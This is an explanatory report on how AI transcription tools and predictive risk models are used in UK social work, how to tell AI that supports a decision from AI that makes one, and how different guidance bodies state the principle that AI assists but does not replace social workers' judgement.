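# AI in social work: supporting decisions, making decisions, and human authorisation of care records

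## Social work decisions, care records and the AI tools now in use

Social workers support people who need help to live safely, such as neglected children and older people who can no longer wash or cook for themselves. In many countries they also act for the state by assessing what people need, deciding who gets public help and, in the most serious cases, asking a court to intervene in a family. So far, artificial intelligence has been used in this work mainly for paperwork. Software now records home visits and drafts notes of them, fills in assessment forms and searches long case histories. An older kind of system gives families risk scores. Professional bodies and governments have mostly responded with the rule that AI may assist a social worker's judgement but not replace it, and that a person must check and accept what the software writes before it goes into the official file. Much of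 the recent evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where councils have adopted the drafting tools quickly.

### What social workers decide

In England the legal duties fall mostly on councils, also called local authorities, and social workers carry them out. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own, similar statutes. A children's case usually begins with a referral, when someone such as a teacher, police officer or neighbour tells the council they are worried about a child. The council then has to decide whether to look into it. Under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, a council must make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child in its area is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Below that threshold, section 17 of the same Act gives councils a general duty to support "children in need", and many referrals lead to this kind of help or to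 no action.

If the enquiries suggest that a child is in serious danger, the council can ask the family court for a care order, which gives the council parental responsibility and often means the child lives away from home. A judge decides whether to make the order, and can do so only on proof of significant harm or its likelihood. The social worker writes much of the evidence.

The Care Act 2014 is the main statute for adults. A council must assess any adult who appears to need care and support, however slight the need looks and however much money the person has. The assessor works through a national list of outcomes, such as eating properly, keeping clean and getting around the home safely. An adult qualifies if an illness or impairment leaves them unable to achieve two or more of these outcomes and this significantly affects their wellbeing. For someone who qualifies, the assessment affects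 how many hours of home care they get, whether their carer gets a break, and whether they can go on living at home. Unpaid carers have a right to their own assessment.

These tests require judgement about what counts as "reasonable cause", "likely" and "significant", and two competent social workers can hear the same conversation and reach different views. Their written records are then often the only way for anyone else to see how they reached them.

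### The care record

The care record is the formal file that a council, agency or care provider keeps on a person or family. It holds case notes of visits and phone calls, assessments, plans, reports and a chronology, which is a dated list of the main events in the person's life and in the case. Most councils keep these records in a database called a case management system. Some of the content is structured, such as names, addresses and dates of birth, but most is free text. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a study for the Department for Education, reports that this often leads social workers to write long, descriptive notes in which important facts about a child are hard to find, although guidance asks for concise, analytical ones.

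The care record has many readers. A colleague who takes over the case relies on it, as does an out-of-hours worker who has never met the family. Managers read it before they approve a plan or a budget. In care proceedings, the social worker draws on it for the statement and chronology that go before the judge. Ofsted inspectors sample records in children's services, and Care Quality Commission inspectors do so in adult care. When a child dies or suffers serious harm, reviewers examine the record in detail. The person it describes can ask for a copy under data protection law.

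Some adults who grew up in care ask for their files decades later, because nobody can tell them why they moved from one home to another. English regulations require councils to keep the file of a child in their care until the child's 75th birthday, so the file of a child born in 2022 who enters care in 2026 must be kept until 2097. Adoption agencies must keep adoption records for at least 100 years. Councils commonly keep adult social care files for much shorter periods, though still for years after a case closes.

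A sentence in a visit note can also reappear in the assessment, then in the chronology, then in a court statement, and at each step it looks a little more like an established fact. A mistake in an ordinary note can therefore matter much more than it seemed to at the time.

### Time spent writing

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 estimate by Lillis and colleagues that social workers spend at least 68 per cent of their time on text-based activity. This includes writing notes of assessments and phone calls, entering data, preparing papers for meetings and writing emails, and it often runs into evenings and weekends. The estimate is based on social workers' own reports and on observation.

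The British Association of Social Workers (BASW), the profession's main membership body in the UK, surveyed 350 social workers. According to Research in Practice, they worked an average of 45 hours a week, with 29 spent on a computer or paperwork and 11 face to face with children, young people, parents and carers. BASW gathered these figures for a campaign to reverse that balance, so some caution is warranted, but they are close to the previous estimate.

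These figures don't show how much of the writing is waste. Research in Practice treat case recording largely as an "overhead", necessary work that competes with the real function of the job, which is relationships, direct help and decisions. Meers and colleagues note that writing is also "central" to practice, since it is part of making an assessment and forming a professional judgement. A social worker who has to explain in writing why a home felt unsafe may discover that the reasons are weak. If that happens often, some of the 68 per cent is thinking time, and a tool that takes over the typing also takes over some of the thinking. This concern doesn't apply to an email that rearranges a meeting.

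### How an AI transcription tool works

An AI transcription tool, or AI scribe, records and transcribes speech, then uses a language model to summarise the transcript. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce plausible text in response to an instruction. A social worker might use an AI scribe when visiting a woman of 82 who has fallen twice this winter.

The worker first explains the tool and starts recording on a phone or laptop. Councils handle permission differently. At Swindon, an early user, the adult social care privacy notice lets people opt out, according to Community Care's *AI could be time-saving for social workers but needs regulation*, a trade press report of October 2024. Speech-recognition software then converts the audio into a transcript. It is less accurate with strong accents, less common languages and technical terms, although some products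 let a council add social work vocabulary.

Next, the language model receives the transcript and written instructions, known as a prompt. The prompt might specify a plain-English summary under certain headings, with a list of agreed actions. For Magic Notes, the best-known product in English social work, the council agrees the prompts in advance. The tool shapes the record most at this step. The model reduces an hour of talk to a page or two, so it leaves most of it out, and it writes new sentences instead of copying them from the transcript. It can also hallucinate, which means producing content with no basis in what anyone said.

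The summary then goes into a template. For the woman who fell, that could be the council's Care Act assessment form, with her remarks about the stairs and about cooking under separate headings. Magic Notes emails the worker the transcript, a summary and suggested actions for the case notes. The worker reads the draft, corrects it and adds what the microphone could not pick up, such as the smell of gas, the unopened post and the way she looked at her son before answering. The worker then copies the text into the case management system.

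This last step combines two acts, review and authorisation. Review means checking the draft against what happened, or against source material such as the recording. Authorisation means that a named person accepts the draft as accurate and lets it become part of the care record. Beam, which makes Magic Notes, told Community Care that practitioners must review all documents before adding them to the system. But a practitioner can copy and paste a draft in a few seconds without reading it, so authorisation can happen without review.

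Swindon promises in its notice to delete personal data automatically within a month. This protects privacy, but anyone who later doubts an entry may have no recording to compare it with.

"Transcription" is becoming too narrow a name for these products. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, points out that many now also write reports or offer decision support, and that errors in summaries may be harder to spot than errors in transcription. Even the "suggested actions" in a Magic Notes email go beyond recording what people said.

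Other tools work on existing files. North Yorkshire has built a search system that lets a social worker type an everyday question, such as whether a child has a safety plan, and get a summary drawn from notes, reports and other documents. A second North Yorkshire tool answers questions about law and policy. *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), from the Department of Health and Social Care, describes Peterborough's assistant, Hey Geraldine, which draws on the knowledge of one experienced occupational therapist to give staff instant guidance. The same department's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) covers the care-planning tools, home sensors, facial recognition used in managing pain, and chatbots available to care providers.

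### How a predictive risk model works

A predictive risk model uses past data to estimate how likely an outcome is, and a worker sees the estimate before deciding what to do.

The builders start with past cases whose outcomes they know. They might take ten years of referrals and mark each child whom a court removed from home within two years of referral. For each case, they also collect facts the agency held at the time of the referral, such as the child's age, earlier referrals and perhaps a parent's contact with other public services. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best link those facts to the outcome. Logistic regression, one common method, adds the weighted facts into a total, z, and converts it into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

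In an invented example, z starts at −3 and rises by 0.8 for each earlier referral and by 0.7 if the child is under one. A family with no earlier referrals and an older child stays at −3, which gives a probability of about 5 per cent. A family with a baby and two earlier referrals reaches −0.7, or about 33 per cent. The software may show the worker that percentage, or a band or colour based on it, next to the details of the new referral. Real models use many more facts and sometimes more complex methods, but they also use old cases to produce a number on a screen.

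If the model is well calibrated, a score of 33 per cent means that about a third of families with similar data had the outcome, but it does not show whether this family will. The outcome is also limited to what the database records. Officials and courts decide whether to remove a child from home, so a model's predictions of removal partly reflect harm to children and partly reflect how agencies behaved in the past.

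Social workers appear warier of AI that predicts risk and need than of AI that helps with administrative work. Research in Practice found low trust in predictive analytics, which it attributed to poor accuracy, bias and other ethical concerns. Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* summarises a survey that the regulator commissioned in spring 2025. Of the respondents, 83 per cent saw potential for AI to reduce the administrative burden, while 46 per cent were positive about its capacity to identify risk and need. The survey had only 203 responses, 155 of them from social workers, so these percentages are rough, but the gap between them is wide.

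### Who uses the tools

Councils have adopted the transcription tools quickly. In October 2024, Community Care reported that 28 English councils were using or testing Magic Notes. Meers and colleagues later reported that over 40 authorities had piloted it. By August 2025, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), more than half of England's local authorities were using language models to support social workers. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, published a study that counted 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care, according to the charity CARE. These figures can't be combined into a growth rate because they count different things (one product, any language model, any transcription tool). They are still reasonably consistent with each other, since England has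 153 councils with social care duties and half of that is about 77.

Magic Notes has competitors. In 2024, Barnsley was already using Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, to transcribe meetings and draft notes. The UK government's AI team, i.AI, built a tool called Minute for councils, and 22 of the councils in its pilot answered a questionnaire for the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. In July, Potter (2026) reported in *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* that Lancashire had since deployed Microsoft's AI across its social care services.

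The number of councils using AI tools is a poor guide to how many individual social workers use them. In a poll that Community Care ran with its 2024 article, 21 per cent of 713 voters said they used AI tools for daily social work tasks. Parker, relying on a later Community Care poll, put the share using generative AI tools with transcription capabilities at around a third in 2025. Both figures are rough because readers of the trade website chose whether to vote. In the Social Work England survey, 40 per cent of the social workers who replied had used AI at their employer's direction, and 24 per cent had used generative AI without such direction, which a count of councils would miss. Some employers forbade AI in face-to-face meetings, while others encouraged it on home visits. Focus group participants described cases where people had entered personal information into publicly available chatbots.

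Central government now openly backs the tools. On 20 November 2026 it published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care in England, which is non-statutory. Three days earlier, Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reported that Worcestershire County Council, facing a £98 million budget gap, was consulting on removing 22 full-time equivalent posts in children's and adult social care and having AI take on the administrative work. Its social workers would use a transcription tool called Beam Notes. The deputy leader described AI as a way of transforming services and denied that the aim was to remove staff. The trade union Unison called the posts critical to safeguarding.

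## Supporting a decision and making one

Councils generally describe the new tools as support for social workers. *Magic Notes*, Newcastle City Council's December 2025 entry in the UK government's register of algorithmic tools, states twice that the product "does not automate decisions". It also states that the notes inform care planning, assessments and follow-up actions. Both statements can be true, so the rule that AI may assist but not replace a social worker needs a clearer account of what counts as making a decision.

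### Two ends of a scale

Decision-support AI produces output that a professional weighs, and can reject, before deciding. Decision-making AI produces output that determines what happens to a person, with no human judgement that could realistically change it. A system still counts as decision-making if the only way to change the outcome is a right to object that nobody knows about, or a reject button that requires the worker to spend an hour on extra forms.

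A spell-checker used on a court statement is close to pure decision support. The algorithm Arkansas used to set disabled people's hours of home care was close to making the decision itself. The risk score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows to staff who screen child abuse calls is somewhere between, as is any tool whose output a worker could reject but in practice never thinks about. Decision support requires the worker to weigh the output, which this worker doesn't do, but a colleague with more time might have changed the result.

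Guidance for the sector tends to overlook the middle ground between supporting a decision and making one, where a professional makes the final decision by accepting whatever the computer proposed. The *AI Glossary for Children's Social Care*, from CELCIS, a children's care centre at the University of Strathclyde, defines automated decision-making as a computer deciding "without human involvement" and human oversight as trained professionals making the final decision, but neither definition addresses this case.

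*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how decisions on Dutch student grants passed gradually from officers to computers. At first, officers judged each application personally, with so much freedom that a head of department could decide against a student he had seen arriving by car. In the mid-1960s the department brought in computers to store information and print the officers' decisions. Printing required templates with fixed categories, which allowed the department to standardise the assessment and then the information that went into it. By the early 1980s officers could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal. They were still formally responsible, but "in practice, they merely pressed a button". After a new Act in 1986, a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

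Bovens and Zouridis describe the computer's role as first supportive, then leading, then decisive, and it is hard to pick a date when it began making the decisions. It is less clear how far social work could follow the same path. They limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and they thought if/then rules were much easier to automate than laws that list interests for an official to weigh. Child protection law requires a great deal of weighing. The Care Act's eligibility rules are partly if/then because they count outcomes, so assessments of adults are probably more open to automation.

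### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) comes from human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. It splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so one tool can do most of one stage and almost none of another.

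The model rates a computer's role in choosing a decision on a ten-point scale that Sheridan developed earlier with Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a human vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for a human, and the levels differ in whether a human is told afterwards. The Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s worked at about level 5.

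In social work the four stages look roughly like this:

| Stage | Social work task | Little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Hearing what people say, finding old records | A recording the worker can replay | A summary whose recording no longer exists |
| Analysing it | Working out what the facts mean together | A search that lists every mention of a fall | A risk score that reduces a file to one number |
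| Selecting a decision | Choosing what to do | A list of all local services | A single recommended care package |
| Acting on it | Carrying out the choice | A draft referral that waits for the worker | A referral that the software sends by itself |

A product's name is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. Centre for Care's *AI in care* (2025) notes that some products sold as autonomous depend on human supervision, while others are presented in ways that play down their AI. It also mentions transcription software that also creates care plans, which moves it from the first row into the third. General-purpose assistants such as Copilot can fit any row. Research in Practice reproduce a list of nine things that office workers do with generative AI, ranging from summarising a document to getting guidance about how to make a decision. A social worker could do both with the same program, so it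 makes more sense to classify each use than each product.

*Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how fair people think automated court decisions are, helps to explain why the summary belongs in the top right-hand cell. It adapts the stages to judges. When information gathering has a low level of automation, the computer displays what it has found and offers ways to filter it. At full automation, it filters and ranks the material without displaying any of it. An AI scribe can move along that range without any change to the software. According to Beam (2025), each Magic Notes summary comes with the full transcript and the recording, so a worker can check the summary against them. In Newcastle, Beam deletes its copies within 120 days, and after that the summary may be all that is left.

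Researchers still use the four stages. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review of software that checks patients' medicine lists, groups the tools by stage. There is also some evidence that the stages matter for safety. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) summarises research in which automating the choice of a decision brought fewer benefits and more problems than automating the other stages. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a flight-simulator experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which imperfect automation harmed performance more when it offered decision support than when it only gave information.

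The evidence does not establish that a council is fairly safe if it keeps AI to note-taking. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on automation in complex industrial systems, accept that such models may not describe how operators behave in real systems. Social work also differs from flying. A cockpit instrument measures a quantity that exists regardless of anyone's opinion, but taking notes on an hour's conversation means choosing which few sentences are important, so some of the judgement happens while the information is still being gathered.

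### Three tests of who decided

People who disagree about whether a tool makes decisions are often applying different tests.

Under the formal test, a decision belongs to the person whose name is on it. Newcastle City Council relies on this test when it describes practitioners as "responsible for the decision making and content". The test is easy to apply and gives families and courts the named person they need to answer for a decision, but the Dutch officers would have passed it every time they pressed the button.

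The override test has three parts: whether the worker can depart from the output, what burden doing so places on them, and how often they do it. The burden may be extra time, an awkward conversation with a manager, or fear of blame if the machine turns out to have been right. In an evidence review for Iriss, a Scottish social services charity, Gillon and Weaver warn that practitioners may feel they lack the authority to challenge a recommendation, or be under too much pressure to check it. They also note that evidence of people overriding AI is limited.

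How often workers override a tool means little unless someone also knows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a team receives 1,000 drafts and corrects 10 of them. If 50 drafts contained a serious mistake, the team missed at least 40. If only 10 did, the same correction rate could be a sign of excellent checking.

The influence test is whether the decision would have been different without the output. Nobody can observe this in a single case, because the worker either saw the output or didn't. A council could give the tool to a random half of its workers and compare the two groups' decisions, but averages can hide the effect. If the tool causes ten people to qualify for care and ten others to be refused it, the share of people who qualify stays the same even though the tool changed twenty decisions.

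The answer also depends on what the social worker would have relied on without the output. In BASW's *AI note taking*, a social worker recalls leaving visits with a "half-legible notebook" and trying to remember the details in bed. A tool that changes decisions by giving social workers a better record does some good. Gillon and Weaver ran workshops in which 16 Scottish justice social workers, who work with people convicted of offences, tried ChatGPT on a fictional risk assessment. Participants valued it as a "critical friend" that challenged their assumptions, and one remarked that knowing a case too well can narrow your view of it. Decision support would be pointless if it never changed a decision, so influencing decisions can't by itself make a tool a decision-maker.

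The override test is the closest of the three to the definitions because it deals directly with whether human judgement could change the result. Its weakness is that workers can only reject what they can see.

### A transcript, and a summary with something missing

In the earlier example of the 82-year-old woman who has fallen twice this winter, a tool that produces only a verbatim transcript of the visit is near the support end on all three tests. The social worker's name is on whatever follows. Correcting a misheard word takes seconds while the recording exists. The transcript may influence the decision, since the tool could mishear "I can't" as "I can", but nobody has selected or reworded what she said.

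Even an accurate transcript can affect how social workers conduct and interpret a visit. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four social workers who visited older people at home in South Korea. Over two weeks, the workers found that it picked up things they had missed, and they corrected its errors when they re-entered the text into their own systems. But they also began to give the recording and the AI's citations some authority, checking their own observations against them. Workers and clients spoke differently because they expected to be recorded. The study is tiny, but the worry is reasonable, because a transcript leaves out things a worker might notice in the home, such as the smell of gas.

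In a talk reproduced in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, chief social work officer at Dumfries and Galloway Council, called his council's tool "a Dictaphone and a typist". That is a fair description of a tool that produces transcripts, but a summary has to leave out most of the recording, and a typist doesn't normally decide what to leave out.

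Suppose the summary of this visit keeps the woman's trouble with the stairs but drops a passing remark that she has stopped cooking and lives on toast. To qualify under the Care Act, she must be unable to achieve at least two outcomes on the national list, which includes using her home safely and eating properly. If she meets the other conditions and has no other difficulties, she qualifies only if the remark is in the record, because her trouble with the stairs counts towards just one outcome.

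A manager who reads the assessment can apply the law correctly and still turn her down. The tool passes the formal test because the manager's name is on the decision. It also appears to pass the override test, since the manager is free to disagree with anything in the assessment, but the manager can't consider the remark about cooking because it isn't there. Only the influence test shows that this omission decided the outcome. The social worker was in the room and can put the remark back, but only if they remember it while reading a draft that seems complete, perhaps two days and nine visits later.

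Wording can have the same effect without leaving anything out. Regulations under the Care Act also treat a person as unable to do something if doing it causes significant pain, distress or anxiety, puts someone's health or safety at risk, or takes much longer than normal. "She manages the stairs slowly" and "it takes her ten minutes to get upstairs and she is frightened the whole way" could describe the same person, but a reader would probably count the outcome as one she is unable to achieve only after reading the second description.

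*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) raises the risk of low-level but persistent gender bias in summaries, which individual workers cannot easily assess. A worker may catch one bad summary, but when the bias is slight, each sentence may look acceptable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many records.

### A list of suggested actions

Morgan also told his audience that the Dumfries and Galloway tool "comes out with actions" after a supervision meeting. The list is a summary if the people at the meeting agreed on those actions, but if the software proposes them, it has moved into selecting a decision, somewhere between levels 2 and 4 of the scale. Both kinds can appear under one heading, and a worker who reads the list a week later may not remember which actions were agreed and which the software proposed.

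Suppose the suggested actions after the visit are to refer the woman to the falls clinic, order a grab rail and review in six weeks. All three are sensible and the worker can easily delete any of them, so this is decision support on the formal and override tests. The list's influence depends mostly on what the worker does next. A worker who treats it as a starting point may add a conversation with the woman's son, whom she kept glancing at before she answered, while another may order the grab rail and close the case. Suggested actions are still less worrying than the edited summary, because the worker can see them and knows roughly what to do with them.

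### A referral queue in a model's order

In the next example, a children's team uses software that ranks new referrals by predicted risk. Researchers disagree on how to classify such a list. Parasuraman and colleagues treated priority lists as a moderate form of automated information gathering. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* also describes a later simulation of target selection, in which the researchers classed a prioritised list as low-level decision automation. CELCIS says an algorithm could help prioritise referrals, provided that it never replaces professional judgement.

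Whether a model that ranks referrals supports a decision or makes one depends largely on staffing. If 60 referrals arrive each day and the team can read all 60, the ranking determines who waits until the afternoon. If the team can read only 50, ten are left over each day, and the same low-scoring families can stay at the bottom for weeks as new referrals with higher scores are placed above them. The same software is then close to deciding which children nobody looks at. Under statutory guidance in England, a social worker should decide on the next steps within one working day of a referral, which limits this danger as long as the council follows the guidance.

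The formal test is little help here. A worker signs the decision on each referral they open, but nobody signs a decision to leave one unread. In principle, anyone can easily override the queue by opening a referral from the bottom of the list. But to know which one deserves it, they would have to read them all, which the queue is meant to spare them.

### A drafted assessment that states a level of need

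Some tools draft the whole assessment. The account BASW published mentions templates for Care Act assessments and mental capacity assessments. Arranging someone's words under a template's headings is a fairly modest task, but if the template has a heading for the overall level of need, the software may fill that in too. For example, it might write that the woman has a low level of need, which equipment and a falls clinic would meet.

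The worker can change this and will sign the result. Changing it takes more work than changing a list of actions, because a different conclusion may mean rewriting the paragraphs that lead up to it. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports on an evaluation, commissioned by Beam, in which practitioners had to correct inaccuracies and assumptions in Magic Notes output and sometimes found this time-consuming. By contrast, *How FormFlow can benefit social workers in 2025*, a marketing piece by the rival supplier System C, quotes an assessor at Cheshire East Council who found it "very rare that you needed to change anything". The assessor describes going back and reading the draft, but the remark could reflect either very good drafts or very light checking.

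The larger problem is that a draft can influence the worker's judgement. People who see an answer before working out their own tend to end up closer to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A worker leaning towards "substantial" may read "low" in the draft, with three tidy paragraphs supporting it, and settle on something in between. If workers routinely sign such drafts without forming their own view, the tool is effectively making the decisions.

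Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)* describes a tool, which Ofsted was still testing in November 2025, that suggests wording for three sections of a children's home inspection report. As a safeguard, inspectors must enter their final judgement before they can generate any text. Ofsted excludes the section on what the home is required to do, because it wants that judgement to remain entirely with the inspector. Inspectors also save the unedited draft and their edited report as separate versions, which would let Ofsted measure how much they change the AI's wording.

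Making the judgement before reading the draft keeps the draft from influencing it, although the draft's wording can still affect how the report's readers see the home. Councils could copy this by having social workers record their view of a person's needs before they open the draft. This would help only if that view came from the visit itself, because a worker who formed it from an AI summary would already have been influenced by the AI.

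### Paper forms shape judgement too

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. A paper form with a box for washing and no box for loneliness also steers an assessment. Social workers who write their own notes leave things out too, sometimes because they are tired or have already made up their minds. Twenty years before councils had language models, Bovens and Zouridis described how fixed templates and digital decision trees narrowed officials' discretion. Decisions were not always better when officials had more discretion. For example, Dutch officials once gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

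The objection is right that no way of recording a visit is neutral, so "the tool shaped the decision" is not a sufficient complaint. But tools can differ in how much they shape decisions. A form supplies headings for the worker to write under, while an AI scribe also supplies the sentences, including their emphasis and order. The scribe's influence is also harder to see. An empty box on a form at least suggests that someone should have asked a question, but a fluent summary gives no sign that the remark about toast was left out.

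People can also challenge a fixed rule more easily than an omission. Bovens and Zouridis mention that the designers of the Dutch grants system built one reading of the travel expenses rules into the software, and that an administrative court rejected it. The court could do that because the reading was definite and applied to everyone. If a council publishes the prompt it has agreed for its AI scribe, people can object to it in much the same way. But a prompt that asks for a short summary of a person's needs doesn't determine which remarks the model will drop from a particular conversation.

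On this last point, the AI is partly better than pen and paper. When a social worker leaves a remark out of a handwritten note, there is usually no other record of it, and the woman has only her own account to set against the file. With an AI scribe there is a recording, which she could ask someone to play back, but only until it is deleted. If the council deletes recordings after a month and a refusal letter takes six weeks to arrive, the recording will be gone before she reads the letter.

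## The co-pilot principle and its versions

The co-pilot principle is that AI may assist a social worker, but the social worker makes the judgements and remains responsible. Organisations across UK social care endorse it in very similar words. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) tells care providers in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026, that AI can "enhance, but not replace human decision making". Cheshire West and Chester Council tells staff in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* that AI should not replace professional judgement. NISCC, Northern Ireland's social care regulator, quotes a social work lecturer who asks what the point of becoming a registered professional would be if prompts and algorithms could settle complex questions.

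These organisations agree less than they appear to, because they differ over which uses count as assistance and what a social worker has to do before relying on the output.

### Copilot the product

None of the three calls the rule a co-pilot principle. In British social care guidance, the word usually means Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The company gave the name to a tool for programmers in 2021 and extended it to its office software in 2023. Social care writers spell the name inconsistently, so a reader could easily mistake the product for the metaphor. BASW's March 2025 guidance, *Generative AI and Social Work*, uses "CoPilot", a review for Iriss uses "Co-pilot", and *Microsoft 365 Co Pilot in Social Care*, an article by the Microsoft strategist McKenzie-Jones, uses "Co Pilot" in its heading.

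A council's use of Microsoft Copilot is not evidence that it follows the co-pilot principle. Microsoft's *How Barnsley Council is transforming local social care with AI* describes social workers using Copilot to summarise a large file when they take on a new case, with the "major risk factors" picked out. One social worker, Sam, follows the principle by always reviewing the summary, which he calls "a really useful start". But a colleague using Copilot could paste the risk factors into an assessment unread, and a worker using another product, such as Magic Notes, could review its output as carefully as Sam does.

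### How well the image fits

An airliner's co-pilot is a licensed pilot trained on that type of aircraft. The captain has the final say, but the two share responsibility for the flight, and the co-pilot can land the plane if the captain collapses. An AI scribe has neither professional training nor a registration to lose, shares no responsibility for the work, and can't make a home visit if the social worker is ill.

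The co-pilot image also reverses the division of labour. Airline pilots usually take turns, one flying while the other monitors the instruments and the first pilot's actions. When an AI scribe drafts an assessment, the software does the equivalent of flying and the social worker monitors it. An autopilot is a closer comparison, since it handles routine work, holds no licence and needs a person to notice when something is wrong.

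Perhaps nobody takes the co-pilot image this literally, and it does make clear who is in command. But it also suggests that somebody competent is watching for the captain's mistakes, and a social worker who believes this has a reason to check less.

Other images imply different amounts of trust. In *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?*, from a CELCIS seminar in March 2026, Singh Cooner and Webb (2026) described one role for AI as a "personal office assistant" that manages diaries, transcribes calls and helps to compile chronologies. A critical friend, unlike an office assistant, is expected to have views on the case. They put transcribing meetings under business support and transcribing home visits under client-facing work, although the software may be identical. Their third category, improving services, could include tools for "prediction and decision making". They were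 describing how AI is entering social work and also asked where humans must remain central, but their third category already goes beyond what some versions of the principle allow.

### From separate guidance to a joint text

English guidance began with children's services. In *Guidance for local authorities on data analytics in children's social care* (2024), the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit announced practical guides on data analytics that it had developed for the Department for Education. At the time, councils were only starting to try AI scribes.

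In adult social care, a roundtable in Oxford in early 2024 grew into a collaboration of more than 70 organisations and individuals, including people who draw on care, care workers and software suppliers. It aimed partly to make up for the lack of official guidance. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (2025), many care workers had not started using generative AI, mainly because they were unsure about policies and had other systems to support them. Others were already using it to write care plans or to get ideas about what a person's symptoms might mean.

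BASW called its March 2025 text "initial guidance" and asked the regulators to specify which uses were appropriate. In May 2026, Social Work England and the workforce body Skills for Care held an event in Birmingham for about 400 people. Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) summarises a roundtable at the event on how regulation could help. Participants disagreed about detailed guidance, which might prevent misconduct cases but would date quickly. Some worried that it would conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own use of AI, and some preferred a few key principles.

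In August, McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) wrote to Scotland's health boards and councils with *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, pending a full framework. That summer, Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, gathered the views of suppliers, sector bodies and English councils for government-funded work meant to inform future guidance. The Department of Health and Social Care published its guide for adult care providers on 29 September, updating one from an older website. Six days later, Lepone (2026), in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*, reported that a charity had called for more help for providers to use AI safely.

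Joint guidance for children's and adults' services in England followed on 20 November. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) is non-statutory and mainly for councils, though its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. The two departments describe it as "foundational" and expect to add to it, and they published a quick guide for practitioners alongside it. The Department of Health and Social Care's press release describes it as a "single national reference point" with principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, welcomed it for keeping practitioners and their judgement central. The press release does not specify who must review or sign off a draft.

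Professional bodies elsewhere are working on the same problem. Ballantyne, in *Artificial intelligence & social work*, writes from New Zealand that professional associations are beginning to shape guidance while vendors promote products they say will automate assessment and report writing. In the United States, the magazine of the National Association of Social Workers began a three-part series in 2026 with Coyle's *AI and Clinical Social Work*, which presents AI as a source of both new tools and risks. Many American social workers are therapists, so the debate there also covers chatbots that people might use in place of a therapist. The University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026) quotes Katie McClain-Meeder, who teaches social work there, calling for "careful and thoughtful integration". That phrase is too general to help a social worker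 decide whether to let software draft a recommendation.

The British versions are more specific, and they differ in both what they permit and what they require:

| Version | What AI may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| BASW, March 2025 | Transcribe, draft, and generate recommendations from assessment notes | Check the output, with more scrutiny for more important tasks |
| Institute for Ethics in AI, April 2025 | Anything that supports the values of care and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach them | Share responsibility between government, developers and users |
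| CQC, May 2026 | Enhance human decisions | Continuously monitor and evaluate outputs and processes |
| Roundtable held by Social Work England, May 2026 | Reduce administration and improve outcomes, with no role in decisions about someone's care | Keep meaningful human oversight |
| Scottish letter by McLaughlin and colleagues, August 2026 | Support professional judgement | Maintain appropriate oversight, with more for higher-risk uses |
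| Provider guide by the Department of Health and Social Care, September 2026 | Help to write care plans and assessments, among other uses | Have a member of care staff review a care plan for accuracy |
| Joint guidance, as announced by the Department of Health and Social Care, November 2026 | Transcribe, summarise, translate, search case histories and identify gaps in support | Exercise professional oversight |

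### Whether AI may have any role in a decision

The roundtable participants took the strictest position, saying that AI must not "play any role in making decisions about someone's care" and that any regulation should make this explicit. Social Work England was reporting a discussion, not issuing a rule, but the participants included the government's chief social worker for adults and social work regulators from the other UK nations.

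Taken literally, this would rule out most of the tools that councils now use. The summary that left out the 82-year-old's remark about cooking played a role in the decision to refuse her care. A search tool that found one old safeguarding note and missed another would also play a role in a decision. Yet the same participants wanted social workers to learn to use AI safely and efficiently. They probably meant that AI may help prepare material for a decision but must not propose the outcome. That rule is workable, but it is much weaker than the wording and would still allow a summary like the one that left out the remark about cooking.

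BASW's version allows more. BASW asks for attention "proportional to the importance of the task", and gives using AI to generate recommendations from assessment notes as an example of a task that needs greater scrutiny. Under the strict version, even on the weaker reading, a social worker shouldn't do this at all. BASW took part in the roundtable, so either its view became stricter over the intervening 14 months or the summary of the discussion left out some disagreement.

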